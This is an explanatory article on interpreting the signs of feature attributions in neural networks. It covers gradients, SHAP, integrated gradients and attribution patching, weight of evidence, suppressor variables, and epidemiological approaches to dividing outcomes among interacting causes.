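# Can signed feature attributions separate evidence for and against a model's output?

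## What does the sign of a feature attribution say?

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to a particular output of a model. A feature is anything in the computation that can be present, absent or changed. It may be an input variable, such as a word, a pixel or a blood test, or a unit or direction inside the model. The models are mostly neural networks, programs that turn a list of numbers into an answer through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training sets the weights, and a large network has billions of them, so a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the network gave a patient a high risk score or chose a certain next word for a sentence. Attribution methods partly explain a single output by dividing it among the features, giving some shares a plus sign and others a minus sign.

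Most people read a positive attribution as evidence for the model's output and a negative one as evidence against it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced their method LIME with a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. LIME shows sneezing and headache in green, as contributing to the diagnosis, and "no fatigue" in red, as evidence against it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, had already designed their pixel scores to be read this way, so that a negative score "contributes evidence against the presence of a structure". Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, used the same terms for regions of photographs and brain scans, and *What is relevant in a text document?* applied them to words. *Generating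 Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) described factors that work for or against a classification.

Reading positive attributions as evidence for the output and negative ones as evidence against it is safe when the features' effects add up. It can fail when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on which others are present. Epidemiologists had the same problem when they tried to divide cases of a disease among causes that act together.

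### A model that only adds

Take a model small enough to check by hand:

$$f(a,b) = 2a - 3b + 1$$

with a = 1 and b = 1, so that the output is 0. Asking what b contributed to that 0 makes no sense until someone fixes a comparison. The comparison input is the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue for it from the ordinary practice of blame: a person who blames a cause has the cause's absence in mind. In a network, a reference input stands in for absence, commonly a black image for vision models and a vector of zeros for text. Here the baseline is a = b = 0, where the output is 1.

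Between the baseline and the actual input the output falls from 1 to 0. Switch on a first, and it climbs from 1 to 3; b then takes it down to 0. Switch on b first, and it drops from 1 to −2, after which a lifts it to 0. In both orders a adds 2 and b takes away 3. The attributions are therefore +2 and −3, and their sum, −1, is exactly the output minus the baseline output. This last property is completeness:

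$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $\phi_i$ (phi) is the attribution to feature i, $x$ is the actual input, $x'$ is the baseline, and the sum runs over all features. Other papers call the same requirement "summation to delta" or "efficiency".

For a linear model, these numbers are uncontroversial. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) describes the canonical attribution as the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its baseline value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that the five methods it compares agree when the model is linear. The everyday reading is also correct, since b lowered this output by 3.

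The constant 1 belongs to the baseline output, so neither feature gets a share of it. Bach and colleagues, in an early illustration of their approach, instead spread the constant evenly over the features. In the example, this gives +2.5 and −2.5, which still add up to the output of 0. But if the constant were 8 instead of 1, b would receive 4 − 3 = +1, even though it still lowers the output by 3. They also give a deliberately bad rule, which divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term, so that every feature takes the sign of the total. Both rules produce numbers that add up to the output, so adding up is not enough to give each sign a meaning.

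### The standard formulas

For a network in general, let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the input and $f(x)$ the one output under study. The oldest and cheapest attribution is the gradient:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. One backward pass, a computation also used in training, gives the gradient for every feature. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) credits the idea to papers from 2009 and 2010. In the linear example, the gradient is 2 for a and −3 for b, which matches the contributions only because both features equal 1.

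A feature's slope and its contribution measure different things. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of total capital after ten years, $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The second investment's slope is almost ten times the first's, which matters to someone deciding where to put new money. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000. The slope and the contribution can also have opposite signs. If b in the linear example were −1, its slope would still be −3, but its contribution relative to zero would be +3. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) notes in passing that the sign of a partial derivative carries a different kind of information.

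Gradient times input turns the slope into an estimate of the contribution:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the example, the method gives attributions of +2 and −3. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, explain it as a straight-line approximation of the network from the actual input to a zero input, which ignores the approximation error and the network's output at the zero input. The two attributions sum to −1 although the output is 0, and the difference of 1 is the output at the zero input.

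On a curved function the approximation can go badly wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. From x = 0 to x = 1 the output rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient methods attribute nothing to the only feature there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over the whole way from baseline to input:

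$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ (alpha) goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, and all features move together along the straight line between them. In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The method always satisfies completeness. For the linear model, the slopes are constant, so the result is again +2 and −3.

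The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout among players. It switches features on one at a time and averages over all the orders in which that can happen:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\Big]$$

F is the set of all n features, S is any group of them that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. f(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values, and the fraction is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. In the worked example above, which has two features and so two orders, a adds 2 and b subtracts 3 in both orders.

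*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this formula into wide use under the name SHAP. It proved that the formula is the only additive scheme that meets three requirements: the shares add up to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model raises that feature's contribution in every context. SHAP fills in absent features from the data, so its baseline is an average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the averages are zero, the example again gives +2 and −3.

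Methods that satisfy completeness can disagree when the model is not linear. Sundararajan and colleagues take the minimum of two numbers at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half. Both attributions sum to the output, and they concede that preferring one over the other is "somewhat subjective". How far such methods can differ depends on the model's curvature. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, showed that, for smooth models, any method that meets a few common axioms, including completeness, equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. For methods that respond smoothly to changes in the model, they bounded that remainder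 by a quantity that grows with the model's curvature, and the remainder is zero when the model is linear.

### From inputs to the inside of a language model

All of these methods date from 2017 or earlier, and their developers tested them mainly on image classifiers and small text models. In 2025 and 2026, language model researchers mostly apply attribution to features inside the network. The output is usually a difference between logits, the raw scores a model gives its options before turning them into probabilities. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The parents", and the output is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Each neuron's baseline is its activation (the number it produces) on the contrasting prompt "The parent".

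An internal feature also allows a direct test. An intervention sets a feature to another value and runs the network again. Activation patching is the standard form: a researcher records a component's activation on one prompt, inserts it into the run on another prompt, and measures what happens to the output. With N components this takes N interventions per prompt. Attribution patching, which came into use in 2023, estimates all of them from a single backward pass. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect and the estimate as follows, with h here for the activation:

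$$\Delta = M(h+\delta) - M(h), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_h M\cdot\delta$$

$M$ is the output score as a function of the activation, $\delta$ (delta) is the change the patch makes to the activation, and $\nabla_h M$ is the gradient of the score at the starting activation. The estimate is a slope times a change, as in gradient times input.

The sign depends on the direction of the patch. In the linear example, patching the actual values into a baseline of zeros gives estimates of +2 and −3, while patching zeros into the actual values gives −2 and +3. Zhang and Wang describe inserting values from the original prompt into a run on a corrupted one, whereas Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, insert values from the contrasting prompt into the original run. A component that supports the model's answer gets a plus under the first convention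 and a minus under the second.

Even with the direction settled, the estimate can have the wrong sign, because the score may curve between the two activations. Suppose the score is $M(h) = h - 2h^2$ and the patch moves h from 0 to 1. The slope at 0 is +1, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 1, but the score falls from 0 to −1. Zhang and Wang propose a warning score that divides the size of the curvature term, $|\delta^{\top}H\delta|/2$, by the size of the estimate, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. A value near 1 means that curvature may change the size or the sign of the attribution. Here the value is 2, and adding the curvature term to the estimate gives the correct change, 1 − 2 = −1.

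Real networks produce the same error. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation between estimates and true effects (an R² of 0.27), and the estimates were too large by a factor of about two. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. Attribution patching predicted that altering the direction words in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of all the alterations tried, but the actual intervention had a negative effect. Across all effects in that model, the correlation between estimates and true effects was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. Zhang and colleagues found that the errors of many components on a single prompt share one sign, so shifting the estimates by an amount learned from a small sample of exact measurements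 makes the rest more accurate. In Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, this cut the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same effort on checking the largest estimates. Such a shared error matters most for attributions near zero, where it can determine the sign. *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) treats the adequacy of the first-order estimate as an open problem that its own tests only partly answer.

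Newer methods change the gradient or the features. Arora and colleagues compared integrated gradients on activations with RelP. RelP holds parts of the network's nonlinear operations constant during the backward pass, then multiplies the resulting gradient by the distance from the baseline. It needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. About 200 of the neurons it selected in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

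Other groups compute attributions for features that a second network has learned. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which replace part of a language model with more interpretable components and trace the influences among them on one prompt. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of every active feature on every other feature and on the output logits, and lets the user check a graph by intervening on it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library's release for models whose weights anyone can download, and researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since published replications on the platform Neuronpedia. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attributions to the features of a sparse autoencoder to study why a model gives harmful answers,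 in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a few active features out of many. People who use attributions in these ways may act on their sign.

### Three readings of a minus sign

People take a minus sign to mean at least three different things. On the accounting reading, the feature lowered this output relative to the baseline. On the removal reading, removing the feature would raise the output. On the evidence reading, the feature is a reason to think the output is wrong. Papers switch between these readings without saying so, often within a paragraph. This seems harmless in the linear example because all three readings fit. Compared with b = 0, b lowered the output by 3. Setting b to 0 and running the model again raises the output from 0 to 3. If the output is a score for flu and b stands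 for "no fatigue", a doctor will naturally take the −3 as evidence against the diagnosis.

Accounting and removal agree here because the effect of b is the same whether or not a is present, and because removal returns b to the baseline used for the attribution. If removing b instead meant replacing it with a typical value of 2, the output would fall from 0 to −3, even though b's attribution is negative. Accounting and removal must also use the same scale, since effects that add on one scale, such as the logit, need not add on another, such as probability.

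Ancona and colleagues make the difference between the two readings precise with a property they call Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every group of n features, the group's attributions add up to the change in output when those features are set to zero. The removal reading is the case n = 1, while the accounting reading relies only on completeness, the case where n is the total number of features. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and reruns the network, satisfies the property for n = 1 by construction, and integrated gradients satisfies it for all features together. None of the methods they compared satisfies it for every n unless the model behaves linearly, which they explain by arguing that one number per feature is not enough to record interactions.

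The removal reading has a mixed record in practice. Ancona and colleagues found that blanking out pixels with negative attributions raised the class score on images of handwritten digits. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. The paper proves that complete methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients do not in general support such conclusions. For example, a positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature will increase the output.

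The evidence reading requires more than the other two, because it concerns whether the output is true. If the formula 2a − 3b + 1 set the temperature of a room, b would cool the room without being evidence of anything. For −3 to count as evidence against flu, the output has to be a score for flu, and the weight on "no fatigue" has to match how often people with and without flu lack fatigue. A network can get that weight wrong. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* shows attributions for two image classifiers given the same photograph of a penguin. The penguin's head comes out as evidence for the class "penguin" in VGG and against it in AlexNet. The minus sign may describe AlexNet's behaviour accurately, but the head isn't evidence that the animal is something other than a penguin.

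## Is a push against the output the same as evidence against it?

To tell a network's arithmetic apart from evidence about the world, as with AlexNet and the penguin's head, one needs a definition of evidence that doesn't mention a model. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defines the weight of a finding as the logarithm of how much likelier it is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

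$$W(H:E) = \ln\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \bar H)}$$

H is the hypothesis, $\bar H$ its negation and E the finding. The weight is positive if the finding is more likely under H, negative if it is more likely under $\bar H$, and zero if it is equally likely under both. Good worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes in the Second World War, and the codebreakers added up scores of this kind. He compares these scores to weights in the two pans of the scales of justice.

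The weight also determines how much a finding should change one's belief in H. The odds of H are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds before the finding plus the weight equal the log-odds after it. Suppose fever is ten times as likely in patients with flu as in patients without it, and "no fatigue" is one fifth as likely. The weights are ln 10 = +2.30 and ln 0.2 = −1.61. Their sum is 0.69, or ln 2, so the two findings together double the odds of flu. A patient's chance of flu would rise from 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) to 33 per cent (odds of 1 to 2).

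### When the weights add up

That sum is valid only if the two findings are independent given the hypothesis. Among patients with flu, knowing about the fever must not help anyone guess about the fatigue, and the same must hold among patients without flu. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, gives the rule for any two findings:

$$W(H:E_1 \,\&\, E_2) = W(H:E_1) + W(H:E_2 \mid E_1)$$

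The last term is the weight of the second finding when the first is already known. It is zero if the second finding only repeats the first. For example, copying a patient's temperature onto another chart adds no evidence for flu.

Dependence between findings can also reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose 50 per cent of flu patients have a fever, against 5 per cent of other patients, and 10 per cent of flu patients aren't tired, against 50 per cent of the others. Taken separately, the findings have the same ratios as before, 10 and 0.2. Suppose also that every flu patient who isn't tired has a fever. Then 20 per cent of feverish flu patients aren't tired. If this is true of only 10 per cent of feverish patients without flu, a doctor who knows about the fever should count "no fatigue" in favour of flu, with a weight of ln 2 = +0.69. Together, the two findings multiply the odds of flu by 20,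 rather than by the 2 obtained from multiplying their separate ratios.

When the findings are independent given the hypothesis, attributions and weights of evidence agree in sign, provided the model's output is the correct log-odds. The output is then the prior log-odds plus one weight per finding. Relative to a baseline of no fever, fever's attribution is the weight of its presence minus the weight of its absence, which is 2.30 − (−0.64) = +2.94 with the figures above. The attribution is larger than the weight of fever but has the same sign, because if fever is more likely with flu, its absence is more likely without flu.

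### A minus sign on an irrelevant feature

Correlated features can break this agreement even in a linear model. Let z be the quantity to predict and n some noise unrelated to it. The model receives two features, $x_1 = z + n$ and $x_2 = n$, and computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$$

The noise cancels, so the output always equals z. At z = 1 and n = 2, the features are 3 and 2, and their attributions against a baseline of zero are +3 and −2. The −2 correctly describes the model, since setting $x_2$ to zero would raise the output from 1 to 3. But the distribution of $x_2$ is the same whatever z is, so $x_2$ alone has zero weight of evidence for every hypothesis about z. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

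Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe this case with two channels of a brain recording, one that picks up both the brain signal of interest and the heartbeat, and one that picks up only the heartbeat. They warn that a surgeon who read a classifier's weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place. In another of their examples, only one of two channels differs between the classes. Its correlation with the class is 0.83, and the other channel's is 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92, but it gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, and this time the uninformative channel's weight is positive.

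The sign on a suppressor comes from the noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the best linear weights for two features with correlated noise, of which only $x_1$ carries the signal:

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

Here c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of that noise. The suppressor gets a minus sign if c is positive and a plus sign if c is negative.

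None of this involves an interaction, which is a property of the function linking features to the outcome rather than of the data, because raising $x_2$ by one lowers the output by one whatever $x_1$ is. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that interaction and correlation are easy to confuse when measuring how well features predict an outcome over a whole dataset. In one of its cases, the outcome is the sum of two independent features. In another, the features correlate at 0.5 and the outcome is their sum plus √6 times their product. In both cases, each feature alone explains half the variance of the outcome and the two together explain all of it, because in the second case the interaction adds exactly as much as the overlap between the features takes away.

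### What the minus sign gets right

One can defend the −2 by replying that $x_2$ is informative once $x_1$ is known. Given $x_1 = 3$, z must be $3 - x_2$, so a higher $x_2$ means a lower z. In Good's terms, the weight of $x_2$ is zero on its own but not zero given $x_1$. The negative sign is therefore correct only when $x_2$ is considered together with $x_1$.

The conditional reading is often the useful one. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate patients who eat breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat. The log-odds of diabetes then come to about

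$$0.4\,(\text{glucose} - 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrate} - 109)$$

If a patient's glucose reading is 135 after a carbohydrate intake of 60, the probability of diabetes is about two in three. If the intake was 100, the probability is less than one per cent. High carbohydrate intake therefore gets negative Shapley values here. A doctor could correctly conclude that a large breakfast explains away the high glucose, but not that it protects against diabetes.

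The conditional defence supports the direction of the effect better than it supports the attribution itself. The attribution of −2 comes from comparing $x_2 = 2$ with $x_2 = 0$, but someone who knows only $x_1$ has no reason to assume that $x_2$ is zero. Suppose z and n are both normally distributed around zero, and n has twice the standard deviation of z. Noise then accounts for four fifths of $x_1$ on average, so someone who sees $x_1 = 3$ should estimate n at 2.4 and z at 0.6. Learning that $x_2$ is only 2 should raise their estimate of z to 1, so the observed $x_2$ is evidence for a higher z even though its attribution is negative.

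Shapley values exist for both comparisons. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes interventional values, which measure how setting a feature to its baseline would change the prediction, from conditional values, which measure how observing the feature changes the expected prediction. In the example, the interventional values are +3 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$, and the conditional values are +0.8 and +0.2. The +0.2 is the average of two changes in the expectation, 0 if $x_2$ is observed first and 0.4 if it is observed after $x_1$. So $x_2$ has opposite signs in the two versions, even though the model and input are the same. The paper sensibly recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley values say which version they used.

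### How attribution methods treat suppressors

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) propose in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that, at a minimum, a method should give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature by itself is statistically associated with the target. Many popular methods fail this standard. On their two-feature problem, Wilming and colleagues showed that the gradient, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a non-zero score when the noise is correlated. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), a benchmark on simulated linear data, also found that many popular methods did poorly when suppressors were present.

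Tests that remove a feature and look for a loss of accuracy don't catch the problem. Without the suppressor, the model can no longer cancel the noise, so its predictions get worse and the high score appears justified. The score correctly reflects the model's use of the feature, but it can mislead readers about whether the feature is related to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model corrects for age, and a doctor may see age listed as evidence for or against a disease that is equally common at all ages. Similarly, a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute such as sex to remove that attribute's influence from another feature.

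Wilming and colleagues' standard has its own drawback, because it denies credit to features that are informative only in combination. If two fair coins are tossed, each coin alone is independent of whether they land differently, so a method that credits either coin violates the standard, even though the two coins together determine the answer. Real suppressors are also seldom perfectly uncorrelated with the target, and Wilming and colleagues concede that the correct score is unclear in such cases.

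### Attempts at a repair

In their neuroimaging paper, Haufe and colleagues fix this for linear models by replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example, the output equals z, which does not covary with $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets zero.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to the neighbourhood of a single input, with a method called PatternLocal. In the paper's small test case, the label is the sign of the product $s_1 s_2$, and the model receives $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$. The best score is $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, and its slope in the suppressor $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$. An ordinary gradient therefore gives $x_3$ a positive attribution on some inputs and a negative one on others, while PatternLocal gives it almost zero.

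They then compared 11 methods on 40,000 synthetic images of simple shapes, and also tested PatternLocal on 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions. PatternLocal did best on most of the harder image tasks. But simple edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes moved and rotated against correlated background noise. Both error measures use the absolute size of the attributions, so the experiments tested whether a method finds the relevant pixels but not whether it gives them the right signs.

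Martin and Haufe change the Shapley value instead. The usual formula conditions on an observed glucose of 135, while theirs assumes that someone has set the glucose to 135. Setting it artificially would cut its link to both breakfast and diabetes. Breakfast then carries no information about diabetes, so its Shapley value is zero, and the correction for breakfast counts towards glucose. In another simulation, a high body mass index gets negative Shapley values even though it is associated with a higher risk of diabetes, and the new formula makes those values positive.

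They also generated 3,000 random linear causal models and looked at how one feature's coefficient changed when they added another feature as context. When the added feature was mainly a common effect of the first feature and the target, as glucose is of breakfast and diabetes, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, but setting it did not. The method requires the user to know which variables cause which. It also needs variables with a fixed meaning, so it does not apply directly to image pixels.

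### Explanations made of weights of evidence

Another approach is to compute weights of evidence directly. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) proposed this, and *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) developed it into a tool. The tool explains a diagnosis in steps, for instance why the model favoured viral diseases over bacterial ones, and then flu over other viral diseases. At each step it shows the prior log-odds separately from the weight of each feature. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) applies the same measure to programs that infer someone's goal from their actions, and assumes that all goals are equally likely beforehand.

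The tool follows Good's general rule, so each feature's weight depends on the features that come before it. In the suppressor example, $x_2$ has a weight of zero if it comes first and usually a non-zero weight if it comes after $x_1$. When the conditional probabilities are too hard to estimate, the tool can treat the features as independent given the class. The order then doesn't matter and $x_2$ has a weight of zero, but the weights may add up to the wrong total. For models whose workings are hidden, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate the probabilities from the model's predictions rather than the true labels. A weight of −1.61 is then evidence against the model predicting flu, and is evidence against the patient having flu only to the extent that the model is right.

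They also watched ten machine-learning practitioners use the tool on a model that sorts news articles into six categories. Seven struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, though participants could still use the weights to answer questions correctly. Some confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

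## What did epidemiologists learn from dividing an outcome among interacting causes?

Suppressor variables cause trouble even in a model that only adds. Interaction causes a different problem. When part of an output appears only if two features are present together, an attribution method still has to divide that part between them, although neither feature produces it alone. Epidemiologists have argued about this kind of division since the 1970s, because most diseases have several causes that act together. Their standard example is lung cancer in people who smoke and work with asbestos. Suppose that four groups of 1,000 people differ only in these two exposures, and that over ten years they have the following numbers of cases:

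| Exposure | Cases per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Asbestos only | 5 |
| Smoking only | 10 |
| Asbestos and smoking | 35 |

The group with neither exposure has 1 case. Asbestos alone adds 4 cases and smoking alone adds 9. If the effects added up, the group with both exposures would have 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 cases. It has 35, so the separate effects leave 21 cases unexplained.

### Sufficient causes

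In 1976 Kenneth Rothman gave epidemiologists a way to think about those 21 cases. *Types of causes* quotes his definition of a cause as something that "initiates or permits, alone or in conjunction with other causes" the events that lead to an effect. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain the idea with a light switch. The switch lights the lamp only if the power is on, the wiring is sound and the bulb works. People call the switch the cause because it is usually the last part to change, but when the bulb burns out they find that the light depended on it too.

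In Rothman's model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome, meaning that the set no longer does so if any one condition is removed. Each condition is a component cause. *Modern Epidemiologic Approaches to Interaction* (Schwartz, 2006) describes the usual diagram, which shows each sufficient cause as a pie and each component cause as a slice. A person falls ill when all the slices of at least one pie are present.

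Two factors act in synergy if they belong to the same sufficient cause, even if they act at different times. In one of Rothman and Greenland's examples, a head injury damages a person's balance, and many years later the person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are both parts of one sufficient cause of the broken hip.

Four kinds of pie can account for the 35 lung cancers. Pies with neither smoking nor asbestos produce the 1 background case, pies with asbestos but not smoking produce 4, pies with smoking but not asbestos produce 9, and pies with both produce 21. Every pie also has unmeasured slices, such as genes or other exposures, which is why 965 of the 1,000 people with both exposures do not get lung cancer.

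The model also explains why the same cause can look strong in one population and weak in another. Removing asbestos prevents 25 cases among 1,000 smokers (35 − 10), but only 4 among 1,000 non-smokers (5 − 1). Asbestos may act on the lungs in the same way in both groups, but smokers already have one slice of some of the pies. The measured effect of asbestos in a whole town therefore depends partly on how many of its workers smoke.

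### Shares that add up to 157 per cent

If nobody in the group with both exposures had smoked, the group would have had 5 cases instead of 35. Smoking is therefore responsible for 30 cases, or 86 per cent, in the sense that they would not have occurred without it. By the same reasoning, asbestos is responsible for 25 cases, or 71 per cent, so the two shares add up to 157 per cent.

This sum is paradoxical only if each case has a single cause. Removing either exposure would prevent the 21 joint cases, which needed both, so they count towards both shares. Counting them once gives 30 + 25 − 21 = 34, the number of cases that removing both exposures would prevent. A case that needed five exposures would count five times, so the sum of such shares has no upper limit.

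Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute in which critics made this mistake. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40 per cent was left. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious, because a single case of cancer can be due to both smoking and exposures at work.

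The figures of 30 and 25 correspond to the removal reading of an attribution, and occlusion would give the same numbers. Completeness requires two numbers that add up to 34, the difference between the 35 cases and the baseline of 1. A complete method must therefore attribute fewer cases to at least one exposure than removing that exposure would prevent.

Rothman and Greenland doubt that it makes sense to divide an outcome among interacting causes. Their example is yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and thinks it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and gives some of the birds white corn, thinks diet causes it. Each farmer is right about what explains the variation in one flock. But every yellow-shanked bird needed both the genes and the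 corn, and Rothman and Greenland see "no reasonable way to allocate a portion of the causation" to either.

### Sixteen response types

A table of risks does not show sufficient causes, so epidemiologists also describe people by what would happen to them under each combination of exposures. *Unraveling Causality* associates sufficient causes with the question "why does it happen?" and these counterfactual descriptions with the question "what if?". A person's response type is the set of their outcomes under all the combinations. Two exposures have four combinations, and under each of them the person either falls ill or stays well, so there are $2^4 = 16$ response types.

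If neither exposure ever protects anyone, only six of the sixteen are possible. Epidemiologists call this assumption monotonicity, and they say that such an exposure has a monotone effect. Here are the six types, with 1 for illness and 0 for health, and the number of people of each type per 1,000:

| Response type | Neither | Asbestos | Smoking | Both | People per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
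| Always ill | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ill whenever they smoke | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 to 9 |
| Ill whenever they have asbestos exposure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 4 |
| Ill with either exposure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 4 |
| Ill only with both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 21 to 25 |
| Never ill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 965 |

The ranges come from limits that *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives for tables of this kind. Suppose that k people would become ill from either exposure alone. They are counted both in the 9 extra cases from smoking alone and in the 4 from asbestos alone. That leaves 9 − k people who respond only to smoking and 4 − k who respond only to asbestos. For the total to reach 35, another 21 + k people must become ill only when exposed to both. Since 4 − k cannot be negative, k is between 0 and 4. The breakdown into 1, 4,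 9 and 21 cases assumes that k is zero, and the four risks are not enough to confirm this.

In the other ten response types, an exposure protects the person in at least one situation. Two of these types are crossovers, in which smoking is harmful or protective depending on whether the person is also exposed to asbestos. In one crossover the person falls ill when exposed to exactly one of the two, and in the other when exposed to both or neither.

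### When either cause is enough

Epidemiologists disagreed about how to classify people who would fall ill from either exposure alone. In *Causal and preventive interdependence*, Miettinen (1982) defined two exposures as synergistic if some cases require both, and as antagonistic if, in some cases, at least one can block the solo effect of the other. Such a person does not need both exposures to fall ill, and neither exposure protects them from the disease, so Miettinen could treat the two exposures as independent.

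This person can also count as a case of antagonism. Once smoking has given someone lung cancer, asbestos can no longer cause that cancer, so smoking has in a sense blocked the effect of asbestos. Greenland and Poole (1988) took this view in *Invariants and noninvariants in the concept of interdependent effects*.

The choice changes how many cases we should expect if the exposures act independently. In Miettinen's account, people susceptible to asbestos may or may not also be susceptible to smoking. Independent exposures would produce 14 cases (1 + 4 + 9) if the two groups don't overlap, but only 10 if all 4 people susceptible to asbestos are also susceptible to smoking. Any number from 10 to 14 is compatible with independence, so Miettinen concluded that even very ample data cannot establish independence unless we know how the susceptibilities are correlated.

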